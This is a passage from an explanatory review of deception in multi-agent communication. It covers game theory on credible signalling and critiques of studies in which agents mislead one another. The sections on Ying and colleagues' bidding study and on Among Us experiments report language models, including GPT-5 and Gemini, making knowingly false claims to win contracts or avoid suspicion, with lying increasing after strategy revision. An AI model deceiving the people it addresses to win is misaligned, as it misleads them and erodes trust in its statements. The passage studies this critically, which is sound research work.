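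The client was another language model, GPT-4o, which chose a winner after reading only what the bidders wrote. A second copy of GPT-4o compared each claim with the bidder's private description and counted the false ones. Its judgements agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample of 50 sessions.

When the bidding models debated each other over several turns, they made at least one false claim in 80% to 92% of sessions, even though their instructions were only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. Explicit permission to misrepresent themselves led to more false claims per session.

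Ying and colleagues then let a bidder reflect on a completed session and revise its strategy. The table shows results for bidders without explicit permission to deceive.

| Model | Sessions with a false claim, before → after (%) | False claims per session, before → after | Win rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88 → 94 | 3.62 → 3.74 | 8 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84 → 92 | 3.02 → 3.42 | 4 → 20 |
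| Kimi-K2 | 88 → 92 | 3.54 → 3.78 | 2 → 32 |
| GPT-5 | 94 → 98 | 3.46 → 3.92 | 6 → 48 |
| Grok-4 | 86 → 90 | 3.26 → 3.64 | 10 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 → 96 | 3.06 → 3.54 | 4 → 36 |

Ying and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Each bidder revised its strategy only once, which can't establish stability, and most sessions already contained lies before that revision. False claims rose only slightly while win rates increased several-fold, so the bidders may have won mainly by becoming more persuasive in other ways.

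The starting win rates are also hard to interpret. In the sessions that produced them, each bidder made a single proposal and the client had instructions to name one of the two as the winner, yet neither bidder won more than 12% of the time.

In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, the researchers told some bidders to compete honestly when revising their strategies. These bidders could still win, and Gemini won every contract, but Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although their measure counts deceptive claims. The instruction evidently did not make these bidders honest, so their success is weak evidence about whether honesty can win.

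The models usually seemed able to recognise their own false claims. When asked to assess their statements, they identified all of the deceptive ones if they had revised their strategies freely or been told to be honest. When they had been encouraged to deceive, Gemini identified only 67% and Qwen 70%. The first result is good evidence that most of the false claims were not simple mistakes.

The two bidders competed for the same contract, but lying was useful because each bidder's interests conflicted with the client's. The client never found out whether the winner could do the work and had no chance to learn from one session to the next. Like Blumenkamp and Prorok's fixed teammates, it kept trusting messages no matter how often they were false.

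A listener that can compare speakers and vote them out may be harder to deceive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies this situation in 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or ejecting all the impostors. The impostors know their own role, kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

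All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, a model released in 2024. The researchers used Gemini to sort deceptive statements into types. It classed 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, and only 2.2% as falsification. Another 0.7% concealed relevant facts, and the rest were incomplete or unclear. None of these types reliably predicted which side would win.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, with a correlation of about 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. That may be part of the explanation, but ejections happen at meetings, and more meetings give players more chances to say something vague.

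It is also unclear how much of the equivocation was deception. The classifier labelled statements by their wording, not their effect on the other players. It also found equivocation among crewmates, who had nothing to hide and may simply have been vague. Under Skyrms's definition, an equivocal statement is deceptive only if it shifts listeners' expectations in the wrong direction and benefits the speaker, and the study found no reliable benefit.

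The two studies differ too much to show why one found mostly open lies and the other mostly evasion. They used different models and different ways of identifying deception, and only the bidders had a private description that directly contradicted what their listener wanted to hear. Together they show that language models can mislead without first inventing a code, but not that misleading language always helps them win.

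Milkowski and Weninger cite a 2025 study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, which also used *Among Us*, as evidence that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. A listener that shares a language with the speaker can understand a claim immediately, but it still needs a way to check whether the claim is true.

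## Changing the game so that messages are worth believing

A listener that can't check a claim may still have reason to believe it if the game makes lying unprofitable. In the used-car game, each side would earn 1 on average with honest messages. But the seller gains from every sale, 2 for a good car and 1 for a bad one, so it always sends whichever message makes the buyer more likely to buy. The buyer gains 2 from a good car but loses 3 on a bad one, so in equilibrium it ignores the messages and never buys, and both sides get 0.

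This result assumes that messages don't affect the seller's reward, that the buyer can't check them, and that the seller can't bind itself to a rule. It also assumes that the buyer and seller never meet again and that each takes the other's behaviour as fixed. Dropping any one of these assumptions can restore the trade, though not always on good terms for both sides.

### Paying the sender for influence

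In most experiments, a message earns the sender nothing by itself. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed this by rewarding agents for messages that altered what others did. They calculated the influence of agent k as

c_k = Σ D_KL[ p(a_j | m_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ], summed over every other agent j

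The first term in the brackets gives the probabilities of agent j's next actions, given k's message m_k and j's situation s_j. The second is the average of those probabilities over all the messages k could have sent, weighted by how likely k was to send each one. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The divergence is zero if j would have acted the same way whatever k said.

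The reward for choosing messages was αe + βc, where e is the agent's ordinary reward from the game and c is its influence.

Jaques and colleagues tested this in two social dilemmas, each with five agents that had separate weights and received a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, but an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short term by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, although all would earn more if they cooperated.

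The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training, using the best settings for each method.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No influence reward, no message channel | 89 | 485 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward for visible actions, no message channel | 190 | 1,073 |

The first two rows differ in both the channel and the reward, so Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had the channel but no influence reward. The agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned significantly more than these for most of training in both games. Their symbols were also strongly related to what listeners did next, but only at moments of above-average influence, which made up less than 10% of the time. The symbols of agents trained without the influence reward had almost no relation to what listeners did next.

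The last row shows that agents could do at least as well without symbols. In one Cleanup run, an agent moved only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still. A neighbour could tell from these movements whether there were apples outside its own view.

Listeners also seemed to benefit. Across 100 training conditions, agents whose actions depended more on messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Useful messages would produce these correlations, but so would settings that make some agents better learners.

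Garrido-Merchán objects that if a listener ignores messages, every message has zero influence, so the speaker has nothing to learn from. Babbling is therefore still an equilibrium, and the influence reward only makes learning less likely to end there. This may be why a similar reward did not help in Eccles and colleagues' experiments.

In the car game, however, the influence reward also creates an informative equilibrium that did not exist before. Suppose α and β are both 1, influence is measured in bits, and the buyer buys only after x. If the seller says x for every good car and a third of the bad ones, it says x two-thirds of the time. The rarer message, y, changes the buyer's behaviour more, so it earns an influence reward of 1.58, compared with 0.58 for x. When the car is bad, lying earns the seller 1 from the sale plus 0.58 for influence, the same 1.58 it gets for honestly saying y.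 The seller therefore has no reason to lie more often, and the buyer still gains 0.5 on average by trusting x.

A reward for influence can also encourage manipulation. Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid this problem because listeners learn only from their own game reward and can ignore anything that doesn't help them. But a listener needs time to learn this, and Blumenkamp and Prorok's teammates were fixed, so they couldn't. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that measures of influence can't distinguish manipulation from communication. Jaques and colleagues also say their result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, because a liar then loses influence over time.

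The settings that worked best in Cleanup raise another doubt, because they gave the speaker no selfish reason to mislead. The agents still competed for apples, but α was 0 for messages, so the speaker learned what to say entirely from its influence and not from the apples it got. Harvest is a better test of communication under conflict because α was 1, although the weight on influence was almost five times as large.

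### Messages that cost more to fake

Influence rewards raise the sender's payoff from informative messages. Another approach is to lower the payoff from false ones. Garrido-Merchán traces this idea to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, in which a message costs some senders more than others. If the difference is large enough, only senders with good news find the message worth sending.

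In the car game, let x stand for presenting the car in showroom condition, which costs the seller 0.5 if the car is good and 1.5 if it is bad. If the buyer buys only after x, the seller's rewards are as follows.

| Car | Reward from a sale | Cost of x | Reward after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A seller with a bad car does better by staying silent and earning 0, so x is reliable evidence that the car is good. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. The buyer averages 1, as it would with honest cheap talk, but the seller averages only 0.75 because it has to give up some of its payoff to be believed.

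Garrido-Merchán suggests that even a small cost can steer agents towards informative messages, and mentions limited bandwidth, delay and the loss of a turn as possible costs for learning agents. But in the car-selling game, a flat cost works only between 1 and 2, where it exceeds the gain from selling a bad car but not the gain from selling a good one. If x cost 0.5 whatever the car's condition, a seller with a bad car would still earn 0.5 by lying, and the message would be uninformative.

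A cost can also prevent communication, as it did in some of Lőrincz and colleagues' simulations, where the agents' interests were already aligned and the cost brought no benefit. The buyer can also ignore costly messages. If it never buys, no seller has a reason to pay for x, so silence remains an equilibrium.

### Messages that can be checked

A mechanic's certificate that only good cars can get would solve the seller's problem at no cost. A seller with a good car would show it, the buyer would buy only a car with a certificate, and each side would average 1. The buyer wouldn't need to ask about a car without one, because the seller would have shown a certificate if the car could get one.

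The same reasoning can reveal much finer differences. Suppose cars in a market are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth. Sellers can either prove a car's true value or say nothing.

1. If nobody offers proof, every car sells for 3. Sellers with cars worth 4 or 5 do better by proving it.
2. Cars without proof are now worth 1, 2 or 3, so their price falls to 2. A seller with a car worth 3 now does better by proving it.
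3. The price without proof falls to 1.5, and a seller with a car worth 2 offers proof as well.
4. Only cars worth 1 remain, so silence reveals their value too.

The buyers get all the information, but neither side is better off on average. Sellers still receive an average of 3, and buyers still pay what the cars are worth. This transfers information but is not communication in the strict sense. Sellers with cars worth 1 or 2 would rather nobody could prove anything, but whenever the seller of a better car offers proof, buyers expect less of the cars whose sellers stay silent.

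The process stops early if some sellers have an innocent reason to be silent. If half of all sellers have lost their documents, regardless of what their cars are worth, cars without proof sell for about 2.57. Sellers who still have documents but whose cars are worth only 1 or 2 can then get a better price by staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have no proof.

It also stops if the receiver isn't suspicious. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' masking test, the winning agent lost nothing by hiding its proposals, because its partner had learned to accept them anyway.

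Silence also stays uninformative when the sender never wants the receiver to know the truth, because a sender that wants the receiver to answer wrongly in both states has no reason to prove either one. A car seller, by contrast, always wants the buyer to believe the car is good, so a seller that can prove this has a reason to do so.

### Committing to a rule in advance

A sender can be believed without proof or cost if it chooses its reporting rule before it learns the state, and the receiver knows that rule. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion. Garrido-Merchán works through their example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible.

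The prior probability that a defendant is guilty is 0.3. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2, so with no further information the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor commits to an accurate investigation, the judge convicts only the guilty 30%.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate one. Let the investigation always report "convict" for a guilty defendant, and do so with probability x for an innocent one. After that report, the probability of guilt is

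0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This equals 1/2, the minimum the judge needs to convict, when x = 3/7, or about 0.43. The probability of conviction is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. No rule can make it higher, because at least half of those convicted must be guilty and only 30% of defendants are.

Half of the people the judge convicts are innocent. The judge is right in 70% of cases, the same share as if everyone were acquitted, so only the prosecutor gains from the messages. Without commitment, the prosecutor would report "convict" for every defendant, guilty or innocent, and the judge would ignore the messages.

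The car seller is in the same position. If it can commit, its best rule is to say x for every good car and two-thirds of the bad ones, which leaves the buyer with barely a reason to trust x. The seller averages 1.33 and the buyer 0. In other games, commitment can help the receiver more. In Sobel and Crawford's model, a committed sender does best by revealing the exact state, which also lets the receiver take its ideal action.

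Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted persuasion to learning agents. In their setting, a sender sees the full state of a changing environment, and a self-interested receiver sees only part of it and takes all the actions. The theory they build on treats each signal as a recommended action and requires that the receiver never gain by doing something else:

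Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [w(s, a) − w(s, a′)] ≥ 0, summed over all states s

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a | s) is the probability that the sender recommends action a in that state, and w is the receiver's reward. The condition must hold for every recommended action a and every alternative a′. If the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the condition for "convict" is 0.3 − 0.7x ≥ 0, so x can again be at most 3/7.

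Two problems arise when the agents have to learn. First, the sender's signals are mostly random early in training, so the receiver may learn to ignore them before they become useful. Second, if there is only one signal for each action, the receiver can only obey or ignore it. A sender that is still learning will sometimes give bad recommendations, which pushes the receiver towards ignoring every signal.

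Lin and colleagues therefore allowed more signals than actions and put a modified form of the condition into the sender's training. They also gave the sender a gradient that includes the effect of its signal on the receiver's action. This gradient follows the sender's own reward, whereas DIAL's reduces the receiver's error. They report that the method was effective in two tests where the agents' interests partly conflict, Recommendation Letter and Reaching Goals.

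This is persuasion between agents with different rewards, but much of the sender's commitment comes from the training procedure. A sender trained only on its own reward has no built-in reason to satisfy the receiver's condition. Once the judge trusted its reports, such a sender would learn to raise x above 3/7, and the judge would stop trusting them. Computing the gradient also requires access to the receiver's policy, which a competitor may not provide.

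Outside training, the receiver needs a way to see that the sender is bound by its rule. Garrido-Merchán suggests frozen weights as a possible form of credible commitment. Even then, the receiver would have to know what the frozen policy does, because a commitment it can't observe gives it no reason to trust the messages.

### Meeting the same partner again

A sender without any formal commitment may still be honest to protect its future influence. In the car game, a buyer discovers a lie soon after the purchase and can refuse to trust that seller again. A seller with a bad car can then earn 1 now by lying, or earn nothing now and keep an average of 1 from every later deal. If δ is the probability that another deal follows each one, the expected value of the later deals is

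δ / (1 − δ)

This is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2, so the seller has a reason to be honest if another deal is at least as likely as not. The buyer must also be able to recognise the seller.

The argument fails if both sides know which deal is the last. The seller would lie in that deal, so the buyer won't trust it there. The seller then has no reason to be honest in the deal before, because honesty can't win it any later trust. The same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first.

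The threat to stop listening must also leave the speaker worse off if carried out, or it won't deter lying. In the market where cars are worth 1 to 5, a seller that always reports the true value receives 3 on average. If buyers stop believing it, they pay 3 for every car, so the seller loses nothing on average, and a seller that values steady income would prefer this. In the simpler car game, repetition can support honesty only because the buyer's distrust stops all sales.

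Cao and colleagues suggested that repeating the negotiation game would make cheap talk more credible, but they did not test this. They did test whether it helps to know who the partner is. They trained one fixed agent against a community of ten, with either one or five prosocial members and the rest self-interested. In some versions, the fixed agent could see a label identifying each member. They then measured how well the fixed agent did against the prosocial members.

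Name tags were most useful for exploitation. When the agents could see each other's proposals but had no cheap talk, name tags raised a self-interested fixed agent's share of the reward available to it from 76–88% to 95–100%. It had learned which partners would give way. Its internal representations of its partners also clustered by reward scheme, although it had only seen how they negotiated.

A code emerged only when the fixed agent and its five partners were all prosocial and there were no name tags. These agents earned 0.98 of the best joint reward, compared with 0.95 for prosocial pairs without communication. With name tags, they earned 0.97 without developing a code. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents had less need for messages when they could identify prosocial partners by name.

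The experiment therefore shows that knowing a partner's identity can replace communication as well as support it. It provides little evidence about reputation, because the agents had no explicit memory of earlier games and could not punish a particular lie. Only agents that shared a reward developed a code.

Lazaridou and Baroni describe experiments by Crandall and colleagues (2018) in which people played repeated games with machines. Cooperation was rare without cheap talk and more common when the players could exchange messages in natural language. But the machines' messages were scripted, and Cao and colleagues point out that the researchers had also fixed how those messages affected the machines' behaviour. The experiments are therefore some evidence that talk can help players cooperate in repeated games, but not that self-interested agents will invent their own messages.

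### Anticipating what the other agent will learn

An ordinary learning agent adjusts its behaviour as if its partner would stay the same. A sender that exploits a code, for example, doesn't account for how the receiver will soon change its responses. With learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), an agent estimates how its partner will learn from the agent's current behaviour, then adjusts in the direction that will be best after the partner has taken that learning step.

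Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference with two agents. The first controls a number x and receives a reward of xy, while the second controls y and receives −xy. Both numbers start at 0.5, and each agent repeatedly changes its own number by a small step in the direction that raises its reward. The pair (x, y) spirals outward instead of settling, and its distance from the balance point at (0, 0) grows from 0.71 to 0.91 in 50 steps.

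With a step size of 0.1, the second agent's next move will change y to y − 0.1x. If the first agent maximises x(y − 0.1x) instead of xy, the pair spirals inward and the distance falls to 0.50. Anticipation has made the agents' learning more stable, but it has not helped them benefit each other, because the game is constant-sum.

LOLA can help agents learn to cooperate when they have something to gain from it. Garrido-Merchán notes that LOLA agents learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners end up defecting. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* describes a game in which two agents earn points by collecting coins, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurts that agent. LOLA agents collected more coins and scored far more points than agents trained by other methods, and could do this even when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its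 behaviour.

These games have no message channel. *Selfish Emergent Communication*, an earlier version of Noukhovitch and colleagues' study of the circular game, provides more direct evidence. It reported that LOLA made communication more stable and effective, especially when the agents' interests conflicted more strongly. A possible explanation is that ordinary agents keep disrupting a code by exploiting it, while a LOLA sender expects the receiver to adjust and so has less to gain from each change to the code.

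LOLA is not essential, however. In the main results of the 2021 version, agents trained with ordinary learning still communicated at small and moderate biases. LOLA also needs a good model of how the other agent learns, which is easier to get in a laboratory than from a real competitor.

### Which devices leave the conflict in place

The car game allows a direct comparison of most of these devices. The table gives each side's average reward from the sale, minus any cost of sending messages and excluding the influence reward.

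| Change to the game | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The seller's training reward includes the buyer's | 1 | 1 |
| The seller earns an influence reward (β = 1) | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| False messages cost more than true ones | 0.75 | 1 |
| Good cars have certificates | 1 | 1 |
| The seller commits to its best rule | 1.33 | 0 |
| The two are likely enough to meet again | 1 | 1 |

Only the shared reward in the second row rewards the seller when the buyer does well. It removes the conflict and leaves the agents with the easier problem of finding a code. But sharing rewards doesn't guarantee that every agent benefits. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of their own and others' rewards, the total reward rose, but in the game Cleanup, every run with a total above 20 left at least one agent without a positive reward.

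Repeating the game partly restores a common interest between seller and buyer. The seller would still gain from selling each bad car, but over many deals it does better if the buyer can trust it. An influence reward gives the seller a separate reason to be informative, but the conflict remains as long as the seller is also rewarded for its own sales.

With costs, certificates or commitment, the seller still wants to sell every car, good or bad, but the buyer can learn something from its messages. These devices provide the clearest cases of communication despite conflict, although commitment can leave all the benefit with the sender. Somebody has to design and enforce the rules they rely on. The case for costs and certificates here is also theoretical, with no experiment showing that neural agents learn to use them this way.

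None of these three devices would help both sides in a constant-sum game. In the two-state game with opposed interests, the sender would not give up any payoff to send a truthful message, would withhold any proof and, if it could commit to a rule, would commit to sending noise. Repeating the game would not help either, because the two sides would have no joint gain to protect.
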